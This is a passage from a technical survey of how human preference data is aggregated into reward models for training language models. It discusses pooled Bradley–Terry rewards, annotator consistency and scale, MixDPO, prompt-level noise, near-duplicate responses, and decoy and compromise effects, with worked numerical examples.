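Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in much the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow, and they were much more alike than real people. Simulated users are not a good guide to how much a personalised reward would help if they are too similar, as can happen when a language model imitates real people, or too opposed, as can happen when researchers assign their tastes at random.

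### What a pooled reward represents

If a developer fits one reward to people with different tastes, the reward represents a kind of average opinion. It gives the higher score to whichever of two responses annotators choose more often, even if a large minority usually prefers the other, as in the earlier example of accuracy and brevity.

With more than two responses, the pooled reward need not even favour what most people prefer. Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, and let pᵢⱼ be the share who prefer response i to response j. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry likelihood to zero gives, for each response i,

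Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

where σ is the logistic function. The left side rises with rᵢ, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by their average share of wins against all the others. This is the ranking that a voting rule called the Borda count would produce, a result that Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite from earlier work.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other two with 60 per cent of the votes. B gets 40 per cent against A but 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so B receives the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A about 58 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 40 per cent. B is defensible as a compromise, since it is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40 per cent.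 But the result depends on including C, because A would have received the higher reward if the developer had collected comparisons only between A and B.

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This can happen even when every annotator has a consistent ranking. No reward can reproduce the pattern, because the three reward differences around the cycle must add up to zero, while the log-odds of the three majority choices add up to 3·log 2, or about 2.1. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

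Dong and colleagues prove that the error of a pooled reward has two parts, one from attributes that fail to distinguish responses people see as different, and one from disagreements that no single score can represent. Richer attributes reduce the first part but can increase the second. In their experiments, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of attributes. In principle, adding attributes cannot worsen the best possible fit, since the reward model need not use them. Any increase in total error must come from limited data or restrictions on the fitted function.

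The average also depends on who made the comparisons and how many each person made. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each user first, so every user counts equally. Eldagla and colleagues, like the standard reward model, count every comparison equally, so someone who labels 1,000 pairs has a hundred times the influence of someone who labels 10. If the 40 per cent who prefer B to A each labelled twice as many pairs as the others, 57 per cent of the recorded choices between A and B would favour B.

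## Annotators who differ in how consistently they choose

A pooled reward gives more influence to people who label more pairs and to people who choose more consistently. Suppose two equally large groups of annotators both give accuracy a weight of 2. One group has a scale of 1. The other has a scale of 0.25, perhaps because its members are tired or know little about the subject. When two responses differ by one unit of accuracy, the first group picks the more accurate one 88 per cent of the time and the second group 62 per cent. As with the careful and hurried annotators earlier, separate logits would give the groups different weights, 2 and 0.5, although their tastes are the same.

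If the developer pools the groups, annotators choose the more accurate response about 75 per cent of the time, which gives a weight of about 1.11. This is below 1.25, the average of 2 and 0.5, because the logistic curve flattens as choices approach certainty. The gap depends on which pairs the annotators see. When the responses are three units apart, the groups choose the more accurate one 99.8 and 81.8 per cent of the time, and the pooled weight falls to 0.76 per unit.

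In this example the pooled reward still ranks the more accurate response first. Differences in scale do more harm when tastes differ too. Suppose the consistent group likes formal language, with a weight of 2, and the other group dislikes it just as strongly, with a weight of −2. The consistent group picks the more formal response 88 per cent of the time and the other group picks it 38 per cent of the time. The more formal response therefore wins 63 per cent of all choices, and formality gets a pooled weight of about +0.53. If the groups had been equally consistent, the pooled weight would have been zero. If τ, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a response that is one unit more formal by almost 200.

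An annotator can have a low scale without being careless. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) defines differences in scale as differences in how strongly people respond to factors outside the model, relative to factors inside it. If an annotator always prefers responses with sources, their choices will look erratic in a model that has no attribute for sources. AI papers that call the scale "rationality" can obscure this.

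### Testing for a difference in scale

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test that separates a difference in scale from a difference in tastes. If two groups differ only in scale, every weight in one group is the same multiple of the corresponding weight in the other. For example, one group might have weights of 2, 1 and 0.6 on accuracy, brevity and humour, and the other 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15. If the second group's weight on humour were 0.6 instead, no single factor would convert one set of weights into the other.

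To run the test, the analyst first fits a separate logit to each group, then a joint model in which both groups share one set of weights and a single free factor multiplies all the weights of the second group. The test statistic is

2 · [(log-likelihood of A + log-likelihood of B) − log-likelihood of the joint model].

With K attributes, the separate models have 2K weights between them and the joint model has K + 1 parameters, so the analyst compares the statistic with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose there are five attributes, the separate log-likelihoods are −500 and −640, and the joint one is −1,142.5. The statistic is 5.0, below the 5 per cent threshold of 9.5, so the data are consistent with shared tastes. The analyst then refits the joint model with the factor set to 1. If the log-likelihood drops to −1,160, the new statistic is 35, above the threshold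 of 3.8 for one degree of freedom, and the analyst concludes that the scales differ.

If the first statistic is too large, the analyst stops there, because a ratio of scales means little when tastes differ. A small statistic may only mean there were too few choices to detect a difference in tastes. The analyst must also know who belongs to which group, and the test requires at least two attributes, since any two positive weights on a single attribute are multiples of each other.

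### The dispute over random scale

Economists often don't know which people choose less consistently, so they fit a mixed logit. From 1999, Louviere and co-authors argued that much of the variation in weights that such models found might be variation in scale, meaning how consistently people choose. Some researchers suggested that people's relative weights were more alike than the field had assumed.

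Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and Wasi (2010) built this idea into the generalised multinomial logit. Person n has the weights

wₙ = sₙ·a + [g + sₙ(1 − g)]·dₙ

where a holds the average weights, dₙ holds the person's deviations from them, and sₙ is the person's scale, drawn from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1. The number g, between 0 and 1, controls how far the scale also multiplies the deviations. Many applications set it to 0, which reduces the formula to sₙ(a + dₙ). The model fitted well on the ten datasets that Fiebig and colleagues tried, and many later papers used it to report how much of people's variation was scale and how much was taste.

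Hess and Rose argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that these models cannot separate differences in scale from differences in tastes. Suppose one person's estimated weights on accuracy and brevity are (2, 1) and another's are (0.5, 0.5). Each weight is a taste multiplied by the person's scale, so the second person could have a scale of 0.25 and tastes of (2, 2), or a scale of 0.5 and tastes of (1, 1). Both descriptions predict exactly the same choices, so more data can't distinguish them. The two people's relative tastes do differ, since no single factor turns (2, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), but the data can't show how much of the difference in the size of their weights comes from scale.

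The generalised logit could also fit better because it allows correlation between weights. A mixed logit with ten attributes can have 45 such correlations, but researchers often set them all to zero to make estimation easier. The generalised logit, as most researchers use it, adds a single parameter that makes all the weights rise and fall together. Hess and Train point out that this parameter will capture correlation from any source. In their example of incentives to buy efficient appliances, people who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, while people who dislike borrowing want the rebate but not the loan. Differences in scale would add more positive correlation. If the estimated correlation between the two weights is 0.3, nobody can tell how much each source contributed. The generalised logit also multiplies a lognormal variable by a normal one,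 which allows more distribution shapes than a normal alone. According to Hess and Rose, a mixed logit with the same shapes and full correlations is the same model written differently.

Hess and Rose accept that scale varies and agree with Louviere that ignoring it can mislead, because a mixed logit without correlations treats differences in scale as extra differences in taste. They do not extend their objection to models that tie scale to something measured, such as a person's age or the difficulty of the question, or to models that draw on a second source of data about scale. Even in these models, they warn, measured differences in scale may partly be differences in taste that the model has left out.

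The critics are right about identification, because their argument is algebraic and a good fit can't refute it. The practical loss is modest for an economist, who seldom needs to separate scale from weights. It is larger for a developer who wants to correct a reward for noise. If an annotator's weights are half the usual size, the developer has to know whether that person cares half as much or chooses half as consistently, because the weights should be doubled only in the second case.

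### Estimating consistency from annotators' profiles

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, start from Fiebig and colleagues' model but tie the scale to annotators' characteristics, which avoids the objection to random scale. They assume that everyone shares one reward r and that an annotator with profile x prefers response A to B with probability

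σ(s(x) · [r(A) − r(B)]), where s(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

Here σ is the logistic function, ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the profile, and γ is estimated. The reward is a weighted sum of a language model's internal numbers. Fixing the coefficient on ψ₀ at 1 sets the scale. If ψ₀ were zero for everyone, one could double γ, halve the reward and leave every probability unchanged. The same problem would arise if ψ₀ were a weighted sum of the terms in ψ, because γ could then absorb it. A further assumption in the paper rules this out.

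Because the model multiplies the reward by the scale, fitting both at once is harder than fitting an ordinary logit. The loss is convex in the reward weights when the scales are fixed, and convex in γ when the reward is fixed, but it may not be convex in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates between a step that improves the reward weights and a step that improves γ. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, if the algorithm starts close enough to those values and errors in one set of parameters only weakly affect the other.

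The method was applied to 42,306 pairs from the opening turns of PRISM, using 2,048 internal numbers from a small language model. Coefficients on the scale were positive for people aged 35 to 44 (0.19), 45 to 54 (0.25) and 55 to 64 (0.28), compared with the baseline group. People who were somewhat familiar with language models also had a higher scale (0.20), while those unsure whether they had used one had a lower scale (−0.08). Fluency in English made almost no difference (0.01). The reported confidence intervals, such as 0.183 to 0.192 for ages 35 to 44, are probably too narrow, because the formula treats all pairs as independent although each annotator supplied about 28.

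The researchers also used the reward to choose among up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. Choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, instead of the highest estimate, raised the score from a separate reward model in 17 of 20 comparisons. With 128 answers, it raised the average score from 244.3 to 249.7. Both rules used the same reward and scale function, so the test supports allowing for uncertainty but does not show whether modelling the annotators' consistency improved the reward.

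Correcting for scale also changes how much each annotator's choices count. In the example with a shared accuracy weight of 2, a comparison by a consistent annotator carries about seven times as much information about that weight as one by an inconsistent annotator, and counts for correspondingly more in the likelihood. This weighting is efficient when annotators have the same tastes but can do harm when their tastes differ. Liu and colleagues let the scale fall below zero, which they interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. If the profiles identified the two groups that disagree about formality, the model would fit their choices perfectly with a formality weight of 2 and scales of 1 and −0.25. It would treat half the annotators as adversaries, and the weight on formality would rise from 0.53 to 2. It would be sensible for a developer to run a Swait–Louviere test on named attributes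 before assuming that such groups share a reward.

### Random strength in each comparison

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, return to random scale and build it into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The ordinary method multiplies Δ, the difference in log(π/π₀) between the chosen and rejected responses, by a fixed number τ. MixDPO replaces τ with a random number b and minimises

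−log E[σ(b·Δ)]

averaged over the training pairs. The expectation runs over a lognormal or gamma distribution whose parameters the method learns along with the policy. Each comparison gets its own draw, regardless of who made it, so the method learns nothing about any particular annotator.

Averaging over b also changes the shape of the logistic curve. If b has a gamma distribution, the probability of a label that contradicts a large difference in reward falls as a power of that difference instead of exponentially. Such a label therefore has less effect as the difference grows, which could help if some labels are mistakes.

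The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each trained model to the same model before preference training, on 425 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
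| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The gains were statistically significant only with Pythia, for both versions on PRISM and for the gamma version on Community Alignment. The gamma version did significantly worse with both models on Anthropic HH, an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Imai and colleagues chose that dataset as a case with relatively uniform preferences, where MixDPO should behave like ordinary DPO.

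They treat the learned variance of b as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset, and find it lower on Anthropic HH. But the mean of b is lower there too. Doubling every Δ and halving every b leaves the fit unchanged, so both the mean and the variance depend partly on how far training has moved the policy. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a better measure, but it still would not isolate differences between people, because with one draw per comparison only the shape of the average curve can be estimated from the data. A low b also lets the policy move further from its starting point, which may be why the gamma version did badly on that dataset.

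### People who use the rating scale differently

PRISM contains many scores from each person, so it is possible to estimate something for each annotator without using a profile. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a line for each of 1,394 people:

score = slope · reward + offset + error.

A generous rater has a high offset, and someone who uses the whole scale has a steep slope. Raj then shrinks each estimate towards the average, in the way described for individual weights. With one line for everybody, the typical error on held-out scores was 25.5 points. Separate lines with shrinkage reduced it by 8.6 per cent, to 23.3 points, and separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0 per cent. Shrinkage started to help once a person had given about five ratings.

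The offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5 per cent, and adding the slopes reduced it by about one more percentage point. Offsets cancel out when the same person compares two responses, and a positive slope never changes which response scores higher. The model therefore ranked 68.3 per cent of pairs correctly both with and without the adjustment.

The slopes also don't directly measure consistency, because scale in the choice model corresponds to the slope divided by the spread of the errors. A person with a slope of 2 and a typical error of 20 points chooses between two responses exactly as consistently as someone with a slope of 1 and a typical error of 10. Raj's method assumes the same spread for everybody.

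This may explain why Raj reached a different conclusion about demographics from Liu and colleagues in the same dataset. Raj compared the slopes and offsets with six characteristics, including age and English fluency. Only the link between gender and the offset survived a correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in offsets. Age may affect how consistently people choose without affecting how they use a rating scale. The narrow intervals around the age effects may also understate their uncertainty.

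### Noise that depends on the prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise level q, which corresponds to 1/μ. Which response an annotator chose reveals only the difference in reward divided by q. Their data also record how strongly the annotator preferred it, and the method translates each level of strength into a margin m that the difference in reward should exceed. The loss uses

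(difference in reward − m) / q.

Known margins can identify q if no set of fixed scores could produce them as differences. Suppose an annotator places response A one step above B, B one step above C, and A only one step above C. Adding the expressions for the first two pairs and subtracting the third cancels the unknown rewards and leaves −1/q. If A were two steps above C, the margins would also cancel and q could take any value. This calculation requires the values of the expressions, but actual data contain only labels, and most prompts have just one pair. Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate q with a small network that pools information across similar prompts and keeps q between 0.5 and 2.

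To fit this network, they train five preliminary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compare each policy's rewards with the margins on the remaining fifth. They then fix q and train the final policy. They also divide each response's reward by its length, because otherwise, as they prove, prompts whose responses vary more in length can appear noisier. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table compares the full method with a version that keeps q at 1.

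| Measure | DPO | Same method, constant noise level | Learned noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against DPO, 400 prompts | – | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Wins against DPO, 800 prompts | – | 56.6% | 65.3% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 16.4% | 17.8% | 21.6% |

A reward model judged the wins against DPO, and GPT-4.1 judged AlpacaEval. The margins and the length adjustment account for part of the improvement, but learning q added 6 to 9 percentage points to the win rates. On the 800 prompts, the full method beat the version with constant noise in 57.7 per cent of direct comparisons. Each result comes from a single training seed. Khorasani and colleagues reran the lognormal version of MixDPO on these prompts, and it roughly tied with DPO, winning 50.0 and 48.1 per cent of comparisons.

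The value of q reflects how far the preliminary policies' rewards fell short of the margins. A prompt may get a high q because it is ambiguous, because the annotators were careless or because the preliminary policy handled it badly, so the improvement does not show that q measures annotators' noise.

### Does consistency belong to the annotator or the topic?

If the same person is consistent about recipes and inconsistent about politics, a correction based on profiles will miss most of the problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for variation both between people and across topics. They also argue that some labels express no preference. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" on three occasions, scoring it 10, 50 and 100.

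In PRISM, when the same person rated near-identical material twice, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent). A robustness check in the same paper gives 55 per cent, but its 43,933 pairs probably include different responses to the same prompt, which ought to get different scores. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators with topics using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For each person and topic, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected in a random set of prompts that the same person had rated. In a model of this ratio, the topic accounted for a variance of 0.036, the annotator for 0.008 and everything else for 0.026. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics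 explained almost nothing.

On these figures, the theme matters over four times as much as the annotator, but the measure is biased towards that result. Dividing by each annotator's own variance removes much of the difference between generally erratic and steady annotators. The ratings within a theme are also for different prompts, so a theme with both mild and extreme requests will have a high variance even if every annotator is perfectly consistent.

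The same ambiguity affects the finding that annotators with below-average ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But someone who considers every question about weapons harmful will have a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a history question from a request for instructions will have a higher one. Removing the second person would remove a taste along with any noise. In the researchers' simulated panels of five people, keeping only the more consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent ones changed it for 11.

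Asking the same annotators the same questions again, in several topics, would be a cleaner test. In the first example of this section, a consistent annotator would repeat an earlier choice 79 per cent of the time and an inconsistent one 53 per cent. People with firm but opposite tastes would all repeat their choices, and so would the annotator who always looks for sources. We can therefore use repeats to tell people who change their minds from people whose reasons the model has left out. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between.

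They also consider the objection that a richer noise model, with parameters for each annotator and item, could account for all this inconsistency. They accept that someone who chooses A over B three times in four may have a weak preference worth learning. They reply that a rating given without any preference should be left out, and that a rating that depends on the wording should be addressed by writing better questions, whereas a noise model would only give both less weight. The distinction is useful, but telling these cases apart requires repeating or rewording the questions.

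### How noise changes the strength of training

As with the trivia and legal questions earlier, noise that differs between topics makes training stronger on one topic than on another. Suppose annotators give accuracy a weight of 2 in both programming and relationship advice, but have a scale of 1 for programming and 0.25 for advice. A neural reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn a different reward for each topic. One unit of accuracy then raises the reward by 2 in programming and by 0.5 in advice. If the starting model gives the more accurate of two possible responses 20 per cent of the time and τ is 0.5, training raises this to 93 per cent in programming and 40 per cent in advice.

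Lowering τ to 0.125 would bring advice up to 93 per cent as well, but it would multiply the odds of the more accurate programming answer by almost nine million and magnify any error in the programming reward just as much. A linear reward with one accuracy weight for both topics would avoid the imbalance. If the topics were equally common, that weight would be about 1.11 and both topics would end up at 70 per cent.

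Group Relative Policy Optimization instead removes the imbalance by dividing rewards by their spread for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues adjust for noise inside the DPO loss. When q is high in that loss, the policy has to change more to fit the same share of wins, but each label has less influence on it. The second effect may be stronger in a short training run.

It makes sense to train less strongly on annotators' choices about advice if they disagree because both answers are acceptable. But if they disagree because they can't tell which answer is accurate, the difference between the answers may matter as much as it does in programming, and the developer needs better-informed annotators. Multiplying the reward by four would also multiply the errors in an estimate based on noisy choices.

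### When the noise is not logistic

A common scale factor cancels out of the ratio between two weights, but differences in scale between people can distort that ratio. Suppose everyone gives accuracy and brevity the same weight of 2, but half the annotators have a scale of 1 and half a scale of 0.25. In some pairs the responses differ only in accuracy, by three units, and in others only in brevity, by one unit. By the calculation at the start of this section, a pooled logit gives accuracy a weight of 0.76 and brevity a weight of 1.11. Brevity appears almost one and a half times as important as accuracy, although every annotator weights them equally. This happens because the average of two logistic curves with different scales is not a logistic curve, so fitting a single logit to the pooled choices changes the weights.

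The economist Paul Ruud showed in 1983 that the estimated ratios of weights can still be correct under a wrong assumption about the errors if the attributes meet certain conditions. It is enough for the attribute differences to be jointly normal. Rubric scores that have only three or four levels and are often zero are unlikely to meet the conditions.

Economists can also estimate the curve instead of assuming it. A single-index model sets the probability of preferring A to B at

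F(w·z)

where z holds the attribute differences and F can be any increasing curve. For each candidate set of weights, the analyst calculates w·z for every pair, draws a smooth curve through the observed choices, and keeps the weights that give the best fit. In the example with two scales, F would be the average of the two logistic curves. The same idea can be applied to DPO, with the difference in log(π/π₀) in place of w·z.

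The extra freedom makes the method more dependent on which pairs the annotators see. The pairs in the accuracy and brevity example would show only that three units of accuracy are worth more than one unit of brevity. The developer would also need pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other briefer. If annotators split evenly when each of these advantages is one unit, the two weights are equal, whatever the shape of the curve. The method also can't determine the overall size of the weights, because stretching the curve compensates for scaling all the weights up or down. The developer therefore has to set the strength of training by adjusting τ.

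A single-index model still assumes that one curve applies to every pair, which fails if noise depends on the topic and the topics also differ in their attributes. The maximum score method, which the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1975, drops this assumption. It picks the weights that rank the most pairs correctly, a measure developers also commonly use to evaluate reward models. The scale can vary between people and topics in any way, as long as annotators are more likely than not to choose the response with the higher reward. However, the estimates improve only slowly with more data. Neither method helps the group that dislikes formality in the earlier example, because the more formal response is still chosen 63 per cent of the time.

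## Choices that depend on the other options shown

The models so far assume that an option's utility stays the same regardless of the other options. People's choices can break this assumption when a list contains near-duplicates, which compete mainly with each other, or when the other options change how attractive an option seems, which is called a context effect. Economists handle near-duplicates by letting the random parts of utility be correlated, but this does not help with every context effect.

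### Near-duplicates in a list

As noted earlier, the logit's odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list. This independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds because the sum in the denominator cancels:

P(i)/P(j) = exp(Vᵢ)/exp(Vⱼ) = exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ).

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give an example in which IIA fails. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so they split evenly between the answers "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added, the dog lovers should still pick "dog", while the cat lovers divide between two words for the same animal, giving shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Under the logit, "dog" and "cat" must stay equally likely, and "feline" is as likely as "cat", so the predicted share is a third for each. Transport economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses a new colour should not change how many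 people travel by car.

The economists' usual remedy is the nested logit, which puts similar options in a group, or nest, and lets their errors be correlated. With "cat" and "feline" in one nest, the probability of "dog" is

P(dog) = exp(V_dog) / [exp(V_dog) + exp(λI)], where I = log[exp(V_cat/λ) + exp(V_feline/λ)].

λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the errors in the nest become more alike. If all three utilities are equal, "dog" is chosen 33 per cent of the time when λ is 1 (the ordinary logit), 41 per cent when λ is 0.5, and close to 50 per cent when λ is near 0. A mixed logit can also produce the right answer if it gives some people a large positive weight on cats and others a large negative one.

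An analyst using a nested logit has to choose the nests in advance. That is easy for buses and trains but hard for free text, where two responses may share an argument but differ in tone.

### Training on choices from lists

Most preference data consists of pairs, but some developers ask annotators to pick the best of several responses. Xu and colleagues show that a logit fitted to such choices can give a higher reward to the kind of response that fewer people prefer. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer concise answers and 40 per cent prefer detailed ones, and each list has two equally good concise answers and one detailed answer. The concise answers get 30 per cent of the choices each and the detailed one gets 40 per cent, so the fitted reward is higher for the detailed answer by log(4/3), about 0.29. If each list had only one answer of each kind, the fitted reward would correctly favour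 the concise one.

How large a majority the popular kind needs depends on how often it appears. Let ζ be the probability that the starting model writes a response of the popular kind, and let n be the number of responses per list. Xu and colleagues prove that the reward favours the unpopular kind if the share of people who like the popular one is below

(ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

This is the average share of popular responses in lists that contain both kinds. For pairs it is always 50 per cent. If the starting model writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time, the share is 60 per cent for lists of three, 66 per cent for four and 76 per cent for eight. Training is therefore more likely to push a model away from popular responses if the model already writes mostly those.

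Xu and colleagues also tested this with a trained reward model and the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who picked an informative answer about 70 per cent of the time, however many informative answers were on the list. A reward model trained on 800 pairs predicted about 70 per cent of choices in new pairs. When each training list had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50 per cent, because the majority's choices were divided among the three informative answers. The published results cover a single question and simulated annotators who differ in only one respect, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how much it affects an ordinary dataset.

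Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairs, though they warn that this may have flaws of its own. In the example with two concise answers and one detailed answer, the conversion would fail if the developer recorded the chosen response as beating each of the others. Of 100 annotators, the 40 who pick the detailed answer would give it 80 wins over concise answers, while the 60 who pick a concise answer would produce only 60 wins over the detailed one. Asking for a full ranking works here, because 60 people place both concise answers above the detailed one. The rank-ordered logit that Gaebler and colleagues fitted to their rankings would also put the concise answers first.

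Some training methods have trouble with near-duplicates even when the data consists of pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, trains the policy until the relative probabilities of two responses match the shares of people who prefer each. Suppose the answer 60 per cent of people prefer can be worded in 10 ways and its rival in 100. Each wording of the preferred answer becomes 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the rival, so the preferred answer gets 15/(15 + 100), or 13 per cent, of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them. Ordinary RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization avoid the problem because they multiply the starting model's probabilities, in which the rival's share is already divided among its 100 wordings.

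### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Near-duplicates can still affect a reward model trained only on pairs. The pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average share of wins, as described earlier, and that average depends on which opponents are in the dataset. Suppose annotators compare three descriptions of Paris, which focus on romance, art and food. They prefer romance to art 60 per cent of the time, romance to food 55 per cent of the time, and art to food 70 per cent of the time. The win rates add up to 1.15 for romance and 1.10 for art, so romance gets the highest reward. If the developer adds a second, almost identical description of food, the totals become 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.70 for romance and 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.80 for art. Art now gets the highest reward, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

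This happens only when no single reward fits all the choices, for instance because annotators have different tastes. If everyone chose according to the same Bradley–Terry model, extra copies would add information about food without changing the order of the other two.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method, with its usual penalty on large rewards, is not robust to such clones. The paper's proposed remedy represents each response as a point and weights it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In the paper's example, three responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response next to the third changes the weights to 0.34, 0.24, 0.025 and 0.395. The two neighbours together have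 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the third response had alone. In the Paris example, the two descriptions of food would share one weight and romance would stay first.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotator. After they added near-duplicates to the data, the topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art, while the weighted version's rewards stayed roughly the same. The researchers caution that real answers to such a prompt may not divide so neatly by topic, and that the case study does not show how common near-duplicates are.

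Their weights also depend on how the responses are represented as points in a space, and they give every region of that space the same importance. A trained model will write some kinds of response far more often than others, so a developer might prefer to weight comparisons by how likely the model is to produce the responses.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose replacing the single reward with a voting rule. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in head-to-head votes. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it, and adding clones of a losing response does not change that. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, the lottery selects A whether or not C is present,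 whereas the pooled reward's choice changes with C. The drawback is that the lottery does not select B, the compromise that every annotator ranks first or second.

### Decoys and compromises

A new option that nearly duplicates existing ones takes votes from them, but some new options cause a similar option to gain votes.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 7 |
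| C (decoy) | 6 | 3 |
| D (extreme) | 10 | 1 |

Options A and B are equally good, so people choose each half the time. C is worse than A on both attributes but more accurate than B. The attraction effect is a rise in A's share when C is added to A and B, even though hardly anyone picks C. The compromise effect is a rise in A's share relative to B's when D is added to A and B, because A is then the middle option.

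The logit predicts that the odds between A and B will not change in either case. A rise in A's share also breaks a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. The nested and mixed logits satisfy this rule, as does any model in which people pick the highest of several utilities that don't depend on the list, because an option that is the best of three is also the best of any pair that includes it. These models can therefore account for "cat" and "feline" but not for a decoy that raises A's share.

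Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) reported the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, beers, television sets and three other kinds of product, each described by two attributes. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The option the decoy was meant to help had a 53 per cent share without it and a 56 per cent share with it. Huber and colleagues thought that many students had repeated their earlier answers, which would make the difference smaller. The effect was much stronger between separate groups of students, who had no earlier answers to repeat. For example, one car's share was 44 per cent without a decoy and 66 per cent with one.

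Huber and colleagues considered several explanations. A decoy that scores very low on one attribute may make the gap between the two main options on that attribute look small. People may also compare options in pairs, and the option similar to the decoy easily beats it.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argued that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option they can best justify. They can justify an option because it is clearly better than another, which would explain the attraction effect, or because it is in the middle. So Simonson predicted the compromise effect, in which products gain share when they become the middle option, and the experiments tended to show it. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. An AI developer who asks annotators to explain their choices may therefore strengthen these effects,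 at least when annotators see more than two responses.

The attraction effect is less reliable when the options are not described with numbers. It does not typically appear when people taste the drinks they are choosing between, or when a photograph instead of a number conveys the quality of a hotel room. This may be because people don't notice that one option is worse than another on every attribute. Simonson describes an earlier version of the same objection, that the numbers meant little to the participants. Fuller explanations of the numbers weakened the effect but did not remove it. Decoys also worked when participants chose between gambles that they then played for money, where the numbers had an obvious meaning. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) cites evidence of context effects outside the laboratory too.

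Annotators usually read AI responses as text, without a score for each attribute, so decoys probably affect them less than they affected the students in Huber and colleagues' study. The effect could be stronger if annotators see scores, or if one response is a copy of another with an obvious mistake. An LLM judge given a table of rubric scores is also closer to the students' situation.

### Models in which the other options matter

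The simplest way to allow for context effects is to let an option's utility depend on the whole list. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, start from McFadden's universal logit, which does this, and break the utility of option j into a sum:

uⱼ = vⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ + Σₖₗ vⱼₖₗ + …

Here vⱼ is option j's utility on its own, vⱼₖ is what the presence of k adds to it, and vⱼₖₗ is what k and l add together, beyond their separate effects. vⱼₖ is positive when k is a decoy that helps j and negative when k is a near-duplicate of j. The compromise effect requires vⱼₖₗ, because A is in the middle only if both B and D are present.

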